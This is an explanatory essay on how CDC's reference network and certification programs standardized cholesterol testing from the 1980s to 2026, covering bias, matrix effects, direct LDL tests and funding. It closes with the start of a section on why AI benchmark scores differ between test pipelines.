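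This made sense because a few unusual samples could shift the average bias, and a company that recalibrated to correct the shift would make its results worse for other patients. But hospitals do receive such samples, and a certified test could be badly wrong on them. This problem mattered more for LDL and HDL tests, where individual samples can give large errors.

The comparison also took place under good conditions, usually at the company's own site. CDC officials told GAO that the network tested only a system's potential to meet the national goals, and that a poorly maintained instrument would not stay accurate.

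Another weakness was that the certificate lasted two years but covered only particular lots of reagent and calibrator, and the manufacturer might sell many other lots in that time. CDC relied on manufacturers to check new lots themselves. It suggested freezing portions of the original patients' samples and measuring them with the old and new lots side by side, provided the manufacturer had first shown that freezing did not change the results.

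CDC's *Total Cholesterol Recertification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004) describes a shorter procedure for renewing a certificate when a company's system had changed only in its lots. It required 10 fresh specimens over 10 runs and applied the same criteria. With a CV of 3 percent, scatter leaves an uncertainty of about 0.9 percent in the average bias from 10 readings, compared with 0.7 percent from 20. Renewal cost $4,000, only $1,000 less than the first certificate, although it used a quarter as many specimens. A company that changed the instrument or the formulation had to repeat the full comparison.

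A certified system could still appear inaccurate in a proficiency survey, because the organizers often sent out freeze-dried serum, which could give different readings from fresh patient samples. CDC asked manufacturers to measure any offset in their systems' readings of the survey material and to tell customers about it. Otherwise, a laboratory might recalibrate an accurate instrument because of its survey result.

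### A shorter certificate for laboratories

A manufacturer's certificate did not guarantee accurate results for every customer, so the network also certified individual laboratories. CDC particularly recommended certification to laboratories that combined an instrument, reagents and calibrators from different companies. Such a combination might exist in only one laboratory, and no manufacturer was responsible for its calibration.

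In the 2004 version, a laboratory needed only six fresh specimens: two below 200 mg/dL, two between 200 and 240, and two above 240. It measured each one twice on three separate days, and the reference laboratory measured it once. The fee was $375. The limits for bias and CV were the same as for manufacturers, but the certificate lasted only six months.

Six specimens give only weak evidence of whether a laboratory has a 3 percent bias. Bowers and colleagues had estimated that a regional program needed at least 23 fresh samples to detect a bias of that size reliably. If a laboratory's results vary mainly from day to day, with a CV of 3 percent, its average over three days has an uncertainty of about 1.7 percent, however many specimens it measures each day. A laboratory with a true bias of 2 percent could therefore fail by chance, and one with a bias of 4 percent could pass.

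GAO reported that 58 percent of the laboratories that applied in 1991 passed, as did 79 percent of those that applied in 1992. The criteria then were much the same, including the limits on bias at 200 and 240 mg/dL and on average absolute bias. The rise could mean that calibration was improving, but some of the 1992 passes may have been second attempts, because laboratories that failed could apply again. The applicants had also volunteered and paid to have their accuracy tested, so the pass rate among all American laboratories could well have been lower.

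### FDA's request

Certification was voluntary for manufacturers too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new cholesterol tests before companies can sell them, but under the procedure GAO described, a company mainly had to show that its device was accurate, safe, effective and substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Its evidence included results from 40 normal and 40 abnormal specimens.

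FDA asked manufacturers to compare their tests with the network's reference method. FDA officials told GAO they did not formally require traceability because some devices already on the market had not established it. Such a requirement would have been hard to reconcile with a review based on equivalence, because a new device could match an older one that had never met the requirement. By 2004, according to CDC, FDA was asking for network certification of all devices that measured total, HDL or LDL cholesterol.

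The network also published a list of certified systems. A company could sell a cholesterol test without a certificate, but laboratories could check the list before choosing an instrument.

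## How far bias had fallen by 2000, and how much the network explains

According to GAO, CDC officials estimated in 1994 that the network had certified 95 percent of the instrument types most common in American laboratories. By 2000, according to Myers and colleagues, nearly 95 percent of the laboratories in two large proficiency surveys used certified systems. But a certificate showed only that a system had stayed within 3 percent of the Abell–Kendall method in its maker's own comparison. By the early 1990s the average bias of ordinary laboratories was close to zero, but roughly a third of them were still more than 3 percent too high or too low.

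### A near-zero average

The best national evidence comes from a joint study by the College of American Pathologists and CDC, which Ross and colleagues published in 1993 as *Matrix Effects and the Accuracy of Cholesterol Analysis*. The 997 laboratories selected from the College's survey each measured a fresh-frozen serum, which behaves much like a patient's sample, and the College's usual freeze-dried material. On the fresh-frozen serum, 900 results had a mean bias of 0.1 percent against CDC's method and a CV of 4.6 percent.

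The sample probably favoured good results. Most of the participants were hospital laboratories, and GAO noted that Ross and colleagues did not specify how they had selected the participants. The researchers also left out laboratories that sent incomplete data, those whose repeated readings had a CV above 10 percent, and those with any result 25 percent or more from the reference value. Removing such results lowers the CV but could move the mean in either direction.

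Ross and colleagues sorted the laboratories by instrument and reagent into 37 groups, which they called methods. The methods' average biases ranged from 5.6 percent too low to 6.3 percent too high. Twenty-six of these biases were statistically significant, and 13 exceeded the 3 percent limit. They reported these 13 as 41 percent of the methods, but 13 out of 37 is 35 percent. The 41 percent probably also includes the two methods with biases of exactly 3.0 percent, since 15 out of 37 is 41 percent.

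GAO reprinted the number of laboratories using each method, 748 in all. Grouping them by their method's bias gives this picture:

| Average bias of the method | Methods | Laboratories | Share of laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3% too high | 7 | 97 | 13% |
| Within 3% | 24 | 519 | 69% |
| More than 3% too low | 6 | 132 | 18% |

The 37 biases, weighted by the number of laboratories, average 0.07 percent, in line with the published 0.1 percent. This average is small because positive and negative biases cancel. Regardless of direction, the average bias is 2.3 percent.

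For a patient whose true cholesterol was 235 mg/dL, the method with the most positive bias would have given about 250, which is classed as high, and the method with the most negative bias about 222, which is borderline. In 2012 the College of American Pathologists estimated that a bias of 6 percent, even with no scatter, would put 22 percent of Americans in the wrong class out of three. A bias of 3 percent would misplace 11 percent.

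Some of the biased methods still did well on total error because their results varied little between laboratories. After Ross and colleagues adjusted the results for matrix effects, 92 to 93 percent were within the 8.9 percent limit, close to the 95 percent that the national goal implied.

### The share of laboratories within 3 percent

A laboratory can be more or less accurate than its method's average, because it also has its own calibration errors. The CV of 4.6 percent on fresh-frozen serum combines those errors with the differences between methods and the scatter of single readings. If a typical laboratory's own CV was still 3.5 percent, as in 1985, the spread of the laboratories' biases was:

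√(4.6² − 3.5²) = 3.0 percent

With a bell curve centred near zero, about 68 percent of laboratories would then have been within 3 percent of CDC's value.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which ran the country's largest hospital system, had a more direct measure. CDC helped it standardize cholesterol testing at 174 clinics and laboratories. GAO reported that 63.2 percent of the laboratories in this program had a bias of 3 percent or less, and 87 percent had a bias of 5 percent or less. The 63.2 percent figure falls between the network's pass rates for clinical laboratories, which were 58 percent in 1991 and 79 percent in 1992.

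These estimates agree fairly well and suggest that about two-thirds of laboratories met the limit in the early 1990s. The true share was probably lower, since every laboratory in the three groups had joined a survey, joined a standardization program or paid for a certificate. The national goal for 2000 was 90 percent.

In 1994 the College sent another fresh-frozen serum to about 700 laboratories, a tenth of its survey participants. The average bias was −0.05 percent, which Myers and colleagues describe as "excellent agreement" with the reference method. But the average had already been close to zero in the earlier study. Progress would mean that fewer methods had a bias beyond 3 percent, and the average can't show whether that happened.

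Ross, Miller and colleagues (1998), in *The accuracy of laboratory measurements in clinical chemistry*, analysed the College's 1994 survey for 11 blood tests together. They found calibration biases in 73 percent of 180 instrument groups. They also divided up the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between laboratories:

| Source of disagreement | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Bias shared by everyone using the same method | 48% |
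| Calibration differences among laboratories using the same method | 31% |
| Scatter within a run | 14% |
| Differences in how methods react to individual specimens | 7% |

Nearly four-fifths of the disagreement therefore came from calibration, although the share for cholesterol alone may have been different.

Later surveys on fresh serum do little to fill the gap. In 2003 the College of American Pathologists (2003) sent a fresh-frozen serum to all of its more than 7,000 chemistry subscribers and obtained reference values for 16 substances, but not for cholesterol.

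A smaller comparison supports the favourable view of the major instruments. In 1996 Thienpont and colleagues split patients' samples to compare four widely used cholesterol systems with isotope dilution mass spectrometry. Myers and colleagues report that all four performed very well. A system that matched CDC perfectly should have read about 1.6 percent higher than mass spectrometry, so the comparison slightly disadvantaged systems that followed CDC's scale.

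### Accurate laboratories that looked inaccurate

The VA also studied how misleading the College's ordinary survey material could be. *Matrix effects on proficiency testing materials*, by Naito, Kwak and colleagues, covered 112 VA laboratories that were already within 3 percent of CDC on fresh serum. Each laboratory received fresh serum and the College's 1990 survey material by mail and measured both three times in a single run.

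Six of the eight instrument groups showed a significant matrix effect:

| Instrument group | Error caused by the survey material |
|---|---|
| DuPont Dimension | −8.9% |
| Beckman CX4, CX5, CX7 | −5.5% |
| Instrumentation Laboratory Monarch | −3.1% |
| Baxter Paramax | −2.4% |
| Abbott Spectrum | −0.3% (not significant) |
| Hitachi/BMD | +0.4% (not significant) |
| Technicon SMAC and RA | +1.3% |
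| Kodak Ektachem | +4.4% |

A Dimension that was accurate on patients' blood would have read the survey material almost 9 percent too low, close to the 10 percent at which a result failed under federal rules. The material could also hide a real error. In the study by Ross and colleagues, laboratories with larger Ektachem models read fresh-frozen serum 4.9 percent too low. If the VA's +4.4 percent applied to those instruments too, they would have read the survey material almost correctly while reporting a patient's 240 as 228.

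Matrix effects also make the laboratories' progress hard to trace. On processed material, the CV between laboratories had levelled off at about 6 percent by the late 1980s. Ross and colleagues later found 4.6 percent on fresh-frozen serum, but much of the difference, perhaps all of it, could come from the change of material.

### Desk-top analysers and doctors' offices

Small analysers in doctors' offices and at health fairs were less dependable, even under controlled conditions. For the five models that Kaufman and colleagues compared in 1990, GAO's summary gives the bias, the scatter of the results, and how often the analysers put a specimen in the right risk class.

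| Analyser | Bias at 200 and 240 mg/dL | CV | Specimens in the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak Ektachem DT-60 | 1.6% and 1.4% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Abbott Vision | 1.3% and 0.8% | 2.0% | 94% |
| Reflotron | 6.3% and 5.2% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Seralyzer | 9.8% and 9.7% | 10.2% | 75% |
| DuPont Analyst | 9.7% and 10.4% | 2.6% | 74% |

The Analyst had nearly as little scatter as the two best devices, but it misclassified a quarter of the specimens because it read about 10 percent too high.

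A device's bias also depended on the kind of blood tested. In 1993 W. G. Miller and colleagues tested five devices on fingertip blood, whole blood from a vein, and plasma (the liquid part of unclotted blood). One device, the QuickRead, had a bias of only 1.8 percent on plasma but 18.4 percent on fingertip blood, where 37.5 percent of its results were false positives, wrongly suggesting a need for treatment. Another, the Liposcan, gave falsely low results for 37 percent of fingertip samples. None of the five met the national goals for both bias and imprecision. A device calibrated correctly on plasma could therefore still give wrong results to the people most likely to use it.

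The Vision's bias varied between studies. It was about 1 percent in Kaufman's tests, but in Miller's it was 3.6 percent on plasma and 8.4 percent on fingertip blood. In a medical practice described in *The impact of office cholesterol testing*, a Vision read 2.6 mg/dL too high with a CV of 2.6 percent, which met both goals. However, the practice checked the device against a standard from the device's manufacturer, so the check could not reveal an error in that standard.

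The AccuMeter, a home test, is another example of how an average can hide errors. Tests on 100 patients found an average bias within 3 percent. But the average absolute bias was more than 5 percent, and 18 to 20 percent of results missed the reference value by more than 8.9 percent. FDA officials told GAO that they had allowed the test to be sold, even though it did not meet the national accuracy goals, because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

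The most detailed evidence for doctors' offices is still the 1988 mailing to family practices in Iowa. *Factors Related to Accuracy in Office Cholesterol Testing* (Erickson, Driscoll and colleagues, 1991) reports that 52 percent of the 122 laboratories that replied were within 5 percent of the assigned value. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, a CV of 4.6 percent implies that about 72 percent of results were that close. Equipment seemed to make a difference in the Iowa offices, since 92 percent of those with an instrument costing more than $7,500 were within 10 percent of the assigned value, compared with 73 percent of those with a cheaper one.

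The Iowa figures may make testing look less accurate than it was, because the assigned values were accurate only to within 3.7 percent. But the epidemiologist Russell Luepker still ranked the settings in the same order a decade later. Quoted in Relias Media's *New guidelines recommend lipoprotein profiles for all cholesterol screenings*, he considered large medical or hospital laboratories the most likely to be accurate, followed by doctors' offices with good quality control. He thought quality control was hardest in places such as shopping malls.

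### GAO's verdict and the health department's reply

GAO concluded in December 1994 that it was "impossible to know" whether laboratories had met the accuracy goals. It accepted that research, clinical and hospital laboratories were reasonably accurate under controlled conditions. Much less was known about doctors' offices, commercial laboratories and mass screenings, where many patients were tested. GAO repeated its conclusion in testimony to Congress in February 1995.

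The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CDC, replied that cholesterol measurement had improved substantially and was more accurate nationwide than GAO's draft suggested. It agreed that laboratories needed better materials for standardization. The draft had also recommended a study of whether measurement error was putting patients in the wrong risk class. The department objected that enough information already existed and that more work would not solve known problems such as matrix effects. GAO dropped the recommendation because the department's agencies were already evaluating laboratory performance.

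The department was probably right about hospitals, where the College's and VA's figures are fairly good. But it had no comparable evidence for the country as a whole, and the studies of small analysers gave reason to expect worse results elsewhere. GAO's verdict was sounder, though its wording makes the situation look slightly worse than it was. The data showed that many hospital laboratories had fallen short of the goal, but not whether 90 percent of all laboratories met it.

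### Why laboratories came to agree

Most of the recorded improvement happened before the network existed. On the College's survey material, the CV between laboratories fell from 11.1 percent in 1980 to 6.4 percent in 1983. Subtracting the scatter within each laboratory, about 4 percent, in quadrature shows that the spread of biases fell from roughly 10 percent to 5 percent. The national education program and the network both came later, so neither can explain this drop.

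Enzymatic reagents and automatic analysers are the most likely causes of the fall in bias, though the evidence is mostly timing. Enzymatic tests spread after 1974, and analysers controlled volumes, timing and temperature, which had varied with the person doing the work. But enzymatic tests alone did not guarantee agreement, since Boerma found in the 1970s that their results differed between laboratories as much as those of other methods. A change in the College's survey material could also have contributed.

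Automation also gave manufacturers more control over calibration. Leech describes a move towards "closed" systems, in which a laboratory depends on one company for its instrument, reagents and calibrators. Data from Ross and colleagues suggest why this could help. The Olympus Demand had a bias of −0.1 percent with Olympus reagents but +5.3 percent with reagents from another company, Technicon. Mixing suppliers did not always cause a large bias, however. The Technicon RA-1000's bias was within ±0.3 percent with either Technicon's or Sigma's reagents.

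Manufacturers could also use NIST's pure cholesterol and serum materials to calibrate to a national standard without the network. Leech estimated that these materials saved industry at least $4.47 for every dollar NIST spent on them between 1986 and 1999. The estimate covers production and transaction costs, not accuracy, but it is good evidence that companies used the materials. In the Netherlands, a national program encouraged laboratories whose results were precise but inaccurate to adopt serum-based calibrators, according to *Minimizing interlaboratory variation in routine assays of serum cholesterol*.

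Federal rules came too late to explain the early fall. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and inspections under them had only recently begun when GAO reported in 1994. The rules also put little pressure on manufacturers to correct a wrong calibration, because many proficiency programs judge a laboratory against others that use the same system, as CDC has pointed out. In 2003 the College of American Pathologists graded laboratories' results on its fresh-frozen sample against both similar instruments and the reference value. A laboratory that passed the first comparison but failed the second still received a pass for accreditation.

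Proficiency testing may still have helped individual laboratories find their own mistakes. In Iowa, 89 percent of the offices that took part measured within 10 percent of the assigned value, compared with 71 percent of those that did not. But busier offices were more likely both to take part and to have expensive instruments, and Erickson and colleagues could not separate these influences.

Other blood tests offer a rough comparison, because hospitals ran them under the same federal rules and often on the same analysers. In the College's 2003 survey, the average result for creatinine, a test of kidney function, differed from the reference value by more than 10 percent in 17 of 42 instrument groups. For glucose, none of 29 groups was that far off. A decade earlier, none of the 37 cholesterol methods had been off by 10 percent.

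The creatinine results show that automation and regulation alone did not produce accurate calibration. Creatinine is a somewhat unfair comparison, though, because a common reagent for it also reacts with other substances and the sample contained very little creatinine. The glucose results show that laboratories could agree well on a test that the cholesterol network did not cover. Miller, Myers and colleagues (2008), in *State of the art in trueness and interlaboratory harmonization for 10 analytes*, found a similar divide among about 6,000 laboratories. More than 87.5 percent of instrument groups met the goals for bias in glucose, iron, potassium and uric acid, but fewer than 52 percent met them for the other six substances.

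### The network's share

CDC's reference method clearly influenced the manufacturers. The average across their instruments was within 0.1 percent of CDC both in the study by Ross and colleagues and in the 1994 survey. If the manufacturers had all calibrated to NIST's mass spectrometry, the average would have been about 1.6 percent below CDC, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But manufacturers had been able to use CDC's scale long before 1989, through serum with values from the Abell–Kendall method, so we cannot credit the network with all of that agreement.

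Evidence that the network reduced bias is weaker. Myers and colleagues, who worked at CDC, wrote that it had "a major impact" on the reliability of cholesterol testing. They cited the share of laboratories using certified systems and the near-zero average bias in 1994, but neither measures a change. They also cited Thienpont and colleagues, who attributed the accuracy of the four systems they tested partly to the network. But Koch and colleagues had found four common instruments acceptably accurate on patients' serum in 1988, a year before the network began.

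A proper test would compare the bias of the same kinds of laboratories on fresh serum before and after 1989. No such national measurements seem to exist from the early 1980s. Even a comparison of 1988 with 2000 would need care, because manufacturers were also replacing instruments, improving reagents and responding to the education program's new goals during those years.

Manufacturer certification could also remove only part of the variation between laboratories. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the methods' biases had a standard deviation of about 2.8 percent. If the network had removed all of these biases, the CV between laboratories would have fallen only from 4.6 to about 3.7 percent (the square root of 4.6² − 2.8²). The remaining variation came from individual laboratories and from the scatter of single readings.

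The network's most distinctive contribution was to compare commercial systems with the reference method on fresh blood. The VA results show that a manufacturer that relied on the College's survey material instead could have introduced an error of up to 9 percent while trying to correct one. Certification also caught systems that did not meet the criteria. CDC (2005) reported that manufacturers submitted 69 total cholesterol methods between November 2002 and November 2004, and that 86 percent passed, with biases from −2.9 to 2.1 percent. About ten methods failed, more than a decade after certification began. Some may have failed because of scatter or outliers rather than bias, but their manufacturers learned of the problem from an outside laboratory and could correct it.

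The network therefore probably did more to keep bias low than to bring it down. Manufacturers could introduce a new calibration error whenever they changed an instrument, reagent or calibrator, so a method that was accurate in 1990 could have an inaccurate successor in 2000.

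## 2000 to 2026: what certification missed and how the system is kept up

Laboratories continued to measure total cholesterol well. In *ADLM guidance document on the measurement and reporting of lipids and lipoproteins*, Cao, Donato and colleagues (2024) concluded from surveys on fresh-frozen plasma that most total cholesterol tests met the national limit for total error. But the education program had made LDL cholesterol the main target of treatment, and certification worked less well for LDL and HDL tests.

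### Separating the particles

LDL and HDL carry the same cholesterol molecule, so an LDL test, unlike a total cholesterol test, has to separate the particles or block the reaction in every kind except LDL. LDL particles also vary in size, density and composition, and some diseases produce abnormal ones.

CDC's reference procedure for LDL, called beta-quantification, separates the particles physically. An ultracentrifuge spins the serum until the lightest particles, mainly very-low-density lipoprotein (VLDL), rise to the top. LDL and HDL stay in the bottom fraction. The analyst measures the cholesterol there by Abell–Kendall, removes the LDL from a portion with heparin and manganese, and measures the HDL cholesterol that remains:

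LDL cholesterol = cholesterol in the bottom fraction − HDL cholesterol

The LDL procedure needs 11 ml of serum per sample, which must arrive unfrozen within a day of collection, according to CDC's *LDL Cholesterol Certification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2023). Even expert laboratories find it difficult. From 1999 to 2002, the network members' biases on LDL had a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, about three times that for total cholesterol. By a count of CDC's published results, members passed 33 of 46 checks on LDL from January 2020 to July 2023, compared with 45 of 53 on total cholesterol using the Abell–Kendall method.

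Most clinical laboratories calculate LDL instead, usually with a formula that Friedewald published in 1972:

LDL cholesterol = total cholesterol − HDL cholesterol − triglycerides ÷ 5

The last term in the formula estimates the cholesterol in VLDL. A patient with total cholesterol of 240 mg/dL, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150 has a calculated LDL of 160. If the total cholesterol test reads 3 percent too high, the calculated LDL rises to 167, an error of 4.5 percent. The national goal for LDL bias is 4 percent, so a total cholesterol test within its own limit can push LDL beyond the LDL limit. The formula also underestimates LDL when triglycerides are high.

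In the 1990s, companies introduced direct tests, which need neither the centrifuge nor the formula. The tests use reagents with detergents and polymers that shield some particles from the enzymes and expose others. Each company uses its own chemistry, and each test depends on the patient's particles reacting as normal ones do.

### Direct tests on healthy people and patients

In 2010, W. Greg Miller of Virginia Commonwealth University and colleagues published a study, described in the trade magazine CLP, that compared direct tests with the ultracentrifuge procedures. They ran eight direct tests for each kind of cholesterol, from seven manufacturers and a distributor, on fresh serum from 37 people with no known disease and 138 people with disease, mostly heart disease or abnormal blood fats.

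| Result | 37 people without known disease | 138 people with disease |
|---|---|---|
| LDL tests that met the total error goal | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| HDL tests that met the total error goal | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average bias of the LDL tests | −6.8% to +1.1% | −11.8% to +4.1% |
| Average bias of the HDL tests | −5.4% to +4.8% | −8.6% to +8.8% |
| Total error of the LDL tests | −26.6% to +31.9% in the second group, −13.3% to +13.5% in the first | (see left) |

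The direct tests gave repeatable results, with CVs below 4.4 percent for LDL and 3.7 percent for HDL, so scatter cannot explain errors this large. The errors came from the way each test reacted to abnormal particles. For a patient whose true LDL is 100 mg/dL, an error of +31.9 percent would give a result of 132 and an error of −26.6 percent would give 73, and no new calibrator value could correct both.

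Elizabeth Leary, one of the researchers, told CLP that "no method can be 'correct' all of the time", and she included the reference methods. Chemists can weigh out pure cholesterol, but LDL is a class of particles whose official definition also includes intermediate-density lipoprotein and lipoprotein(a). When a patient has very unusual particles, some of the disagreement between methods may therefore come from differences in which particles they measure as LDL. That disagreement still counts against the direct tests, because doctors' treatment thresholds are based on the older definition.

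The study caused alarm in Japan, where health checks relied on direct LDL tests. Takashi Miida, who led a series of Japanese comparisons, objected in *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing* that Miller's group had included patients with very rare disorders. His group tested 12 reagents on healthy people and patients with common diseases. Most agreed well with beta-quantification in the healthy group, but some read too high. The makers of those reagents withdrew or improved them or changed the calibrator values, and eventually only four companies sold LDL reagents of their own design. A later study found the remaining reagents accurate enough for clinical use.

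Miida's objection is fair when applied to how often ordinary patients get a bad result, but the withdrawals confirm that some products on the market had performed poorly.

Direct tests for LDL cholesterol still give different results. *Harmonisation of Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Results Obtained with Different Direct Methods* (Ćwiklińska and Fijałkowska, 2025) analysed 1,495 results from an international survey between January 2020 and October 2025. The organizers sent out 34 fresh, unprocessed serums, each from one donor. The median CV between laboratories was 8.7 percent, almost twice the 4.6 percent that Ross and colleagues had found for total cholesterol three decades earlier. On samples with high triglycerides, Abbott's tests typically read about 15 mg/dL above the consensus and Roche's about 8 mg/dL below it. The survey had no reference values, so it cannot show which company's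 tests were more accurate.

Agreement was worst at low LDL, where the median CV was 14.2 percent. On six samples below about 70 mg/dL, the median result was 55 with Roche's tests and 67 with Abbott's. These low levels matter more now because treatment targets have fallen.

Two newer equations estimate VLDL cholesterol more accurately than Friedewald's formula when triglycerides are high, and Cao and colleagues suggested that they could remove the need for direct LDL tests. Most laboratories still used Friedewald's formula in 2024. All three equations start from total cholesterol, so if laboratories went back to calculating LDL cholesterol, the calibration of total cholesterol tests would matter more.

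### Judging individual samples

A direct test could pass certification and still make large errors on some patients. As with total cholesterol, manufacturers left out samples with known interfering substances, and most criteria were averages. Suppose a test is wrong by 3 percent on 39 samples and by 25 percent on the fortieth. Its average absolute bias is 3.55 percent, within the LDL limit of 4 percent. The outlier rule would probably flag the fortieth sample, but the manufacturer is allowed to drop one outlier.

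Since June 2018, manufacturers seeking an LDL certificate have also had to test five samples from patients whose conditions might interfere with the test. At least one donor must have diabetes, one must have triglycerides above 400 mg/dL, and one must have cirrhosis. The manufacturer can choose the other two from a list that includes kidney disease, inherited disorders of blood fats and treatment with cholesterol-lowering drugs.

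Uliana Danilenko, a chemist at CDC, wrote in *CDC's Progress on CVD Biomarker Standardization* (2021) that CDC was adding the bias of individual samples to its certification process. Certification data had shown that calibration notably reduced average bias, but that errors in individual samples could still be large.

For LDL, that change was still incomplete in July 2023. Manufacturers had to submit the five extra samples, but the results did not affect whether they passed. CDC planned to count such samples in future. It has gone further with triglycerides, limiting the total error of each measurement to 13.3 percent.

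Five samples can reveal a serious fault but are too few to show how often it occurs, and a result from one donor with cirrhosis is weak evidence about cirrhosis in general. The protocol also checks LDL bias at 100, 130 and 160 mg/dL, all above the levels where Ćwiklińska and Fijałkowska found the worst agreement. Danilenko noted that the accuracy criteria were more than 20 years old. CDC adopts such criteria from outside experts and was supporting a group revising them.

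### Two reference methods for total cholesterol

In 2011 CDC published its own isotope dilution procedure for total cholesterol, which avoids Abell–Kendall's offset of about 1.6 percent. CDC now runs both methods and calibrates them with NIST materials.

It issues separate certificates for the mass spectrometry and Abell–Kendall scales. A test that reads 2 percent below mass spectrometry is within the 3 percent limit on that scale, but it would fail on the Abell–Kendall scale, where it reads about 3.5 percent low. A laboratory therefore needs to know which reference a manufacturer used.

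The main reason to replace the Abell–Kendall method is the shortage of people who can run it. Miida wrote that his group feared there would soon be "no successor". By 2023 only one of the network's eight members, Medpace in Cincinnati, was in the United States, compared with five of 11 in 2000. Seven of the eight ran Abell–Kendall, while the national metrology laboratory in Paris used only mass spectrometry.

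Mass spectrometry is not yet clearly more dependable than Abell–Kendall when network members use it. Between 2020 and 2023, members passed 26 of 32 checks (81 percent) with mass spectrometry and 85 percent with Abell–Kendall. One laboratory, in Argentina, accounted for half of the Abell–Kendall failures.

Abell–Kendall is harder to retire because the reference procedures for LDL and HDL still use it to measure cholesterol after the ultracentrifuge has separated the particles. Members must also succeed with it on total cholesterol to qualify for LDL or HDL. According to *Global Standardization of Lipid/Lipoprotein Testing*, there was not yet enough data on how the two methods differ in the separated fractions. If the sterols that cause most of the offset are unevenly distributed among the particles, the 1.6 percent figure will not apply to LDL and HDL separately.

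Miida proposed measuring those differences first and then seeking agreement from epidemiologists and doctors. Until they agree, running both methods on the same serum preserves the link to the old heart studies. It also lets CDC convert results if Abell–Kendall eventually goes out of use.

### Who pays, and what the program is worth

In 2008 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ended 50 years of funding for CDC's lipid standardization to save money. The Lipid Standardization Program and the network together cost about $1.7 million a year. In 2011 CDC was still paying for both, but Hoerger and colleagues warned that they might not be able to continue in the same form.

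Their study began as a response to the withdrawal. An association of state chronic disease directors asked for it, and one of its staff was an author. The calculation multiplied three numbers:

annual benefit = life-years saved × share due to the programs × value of a life-year

Earlier research had estimated that lower cholesterol and statin treatment saved 1.35 million life-years in 2000, compared with what would have happened at 1980 levels. The other two numbers were much less certain.

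| Share due to the programs | At $50,000 per life-year | At $113,000 | At $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $338 million | $763 million | $2.0 billion |
| 1% | $676 million | $1.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 5% | $3.4 billion | $7.6 billion | $20.3 billion |

The study estimates a benefit of $338 million to $7.6 billion. The 5 percent share was the median guess of four experts, whose answers ranged from 2–3 percent to more than 50 percent. At $113,000 per life-year, those answers would put the benefit at about $3 billion to more than $76 billion. The researchers added the lower shares themselves as more cautious assumptions.

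Such figures support the view that the programs were worth their cost, but they cannot establish how much the programs were worth. At $50,000 per life-year, a share of only 0.0025 percent would cover the $1.7 million cost, which excludes what manufacturers and laboratories spent on taking part.

The benefit that matters for future funding is what patients would lose if the programs closed. Hoerger and colleagues thought it unlikely that bias would return to its 1980 level. Their example assumes that the programs deserve 1 percent of the credit and that closure would undo a tenth of that. Under those assumptions, the loss would be about $68 million a year at the lowest value of a life-year, still 40 times the cost of the programs.

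### Catching a shift between certificates

CDC also needs to notice changes during the two years between a manufacturer's certificates. The Lipid Standardization Program, which began with research laboratories, now collects weekly data from individual clinical and research laboratories. Danilenko described a case where these data revealed a small shift in one manufacturer's calibration. By her account, CDC traced the source, and the manufacturer corrected the problem before it affected patient care. She did not name the company or give the size of the shift.

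Pooling results makes small shifts easier to see. If 30 laboratories use the same system and each sends one result a week with a CV of 3 percent, their weekly average has an uncertainty from scatter of about 0.5 percent. A single laboratory would need 30 weeks of results to reach the same precision. It might also blame its own staff or equipment for a change that came from the manufacturer.

The weekly program has an important gap, however. It issues certificates for total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides, but not for LDL.

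### The program in 2026

The system was still running in 2026. CDC's *CVD Certified Assays and Participants*, updated that October, listed laboratories certified through the first quarter of the year. CDC's *Certificate of Analytical Quality* for Medpace covered August 2025 to January 2026 and included total cholesterol by Abell–Kendall, 74 years after the method's original paper. An outside body accredited CDC's reference laboratory in February 2024 under two international standards for calibration laboratories.

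Public information about commercial tests was less current. CDC's *List of Analytical Systems & Reagents Certified for Total Cholesterol by Abell-Kendall* (2024) dates from March 2024. Because certificates last two years, every certificate on it had expired by the end of March 2026. Manufacturers may have renewed them, but a laboratory choosing an instrument could not tell from the list. The October 2026 page still gave 34 total cholesterol certificates for the "last 12 months", the same number that CDC's *List of CRMLN Certified Manufacturers* showed in 2024.

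CDC's *Division of Laboratory Sciences FY 2025 Annual Report* mentioned "concerning trends" in the accuracy of tests for heart and thyroid disease. It gave no figures and did not name the tests, so the trends may not involve total cholesterol. They still suggest that accuracy can slip after manufacturers have achieved it. The division described itself as the only American laboratory of its kind, so there would be no obvious substitute if it stopped checking.

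Wittenberg and Borst (2025), in *Trump admin guts CDC's climate and environment offices*, reported that layoffs in April 2025 hit CDC's work on lead poisoning, among other subjects. The cholesterol laboratory belongs to the same environmental health centre as the lead poisoning work. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported that the agency as a whole had lost 30 percent of its workforce and was slow to rehire.

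There is no clear evidence that the cuts reached the cholesterol program, and its certificates show that the core work continued. The outdated lists date from a year before the layoffs, so they are not a sign of staff lost to the cuts.

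## 2023 to 2026: the same AI test gives different scores

AI developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a list of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Most of these systems are language models, which take a text, called the prompt, and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

An AI evaluator scores a system's output. It can be a program that looks for an answer such as the letter B or checks whether computer code works, a person, or a second language model that grades the answer. Test software, often called a harness, sends out the tasks, collects the output and calculates the average score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the product of five stages: choosing the data, writing the prompt, running the model, scoring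 each answer and averaging the scores. A change at any stage can change the score even when the model stays the same.

A reference implementation is a designated version of a test against which people check other versions. Many benchmarks have none that everyone uses. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Its creators published code for running it, but testers now usually write their own.

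### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023 the company Hugging Face ran a public ranking of open models called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that the top model, LLaMA-65B, scored far lower there on the MMLU benchmark than in its developers' paper. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four possible answers, so there seemed to be little room for the scores to differ.

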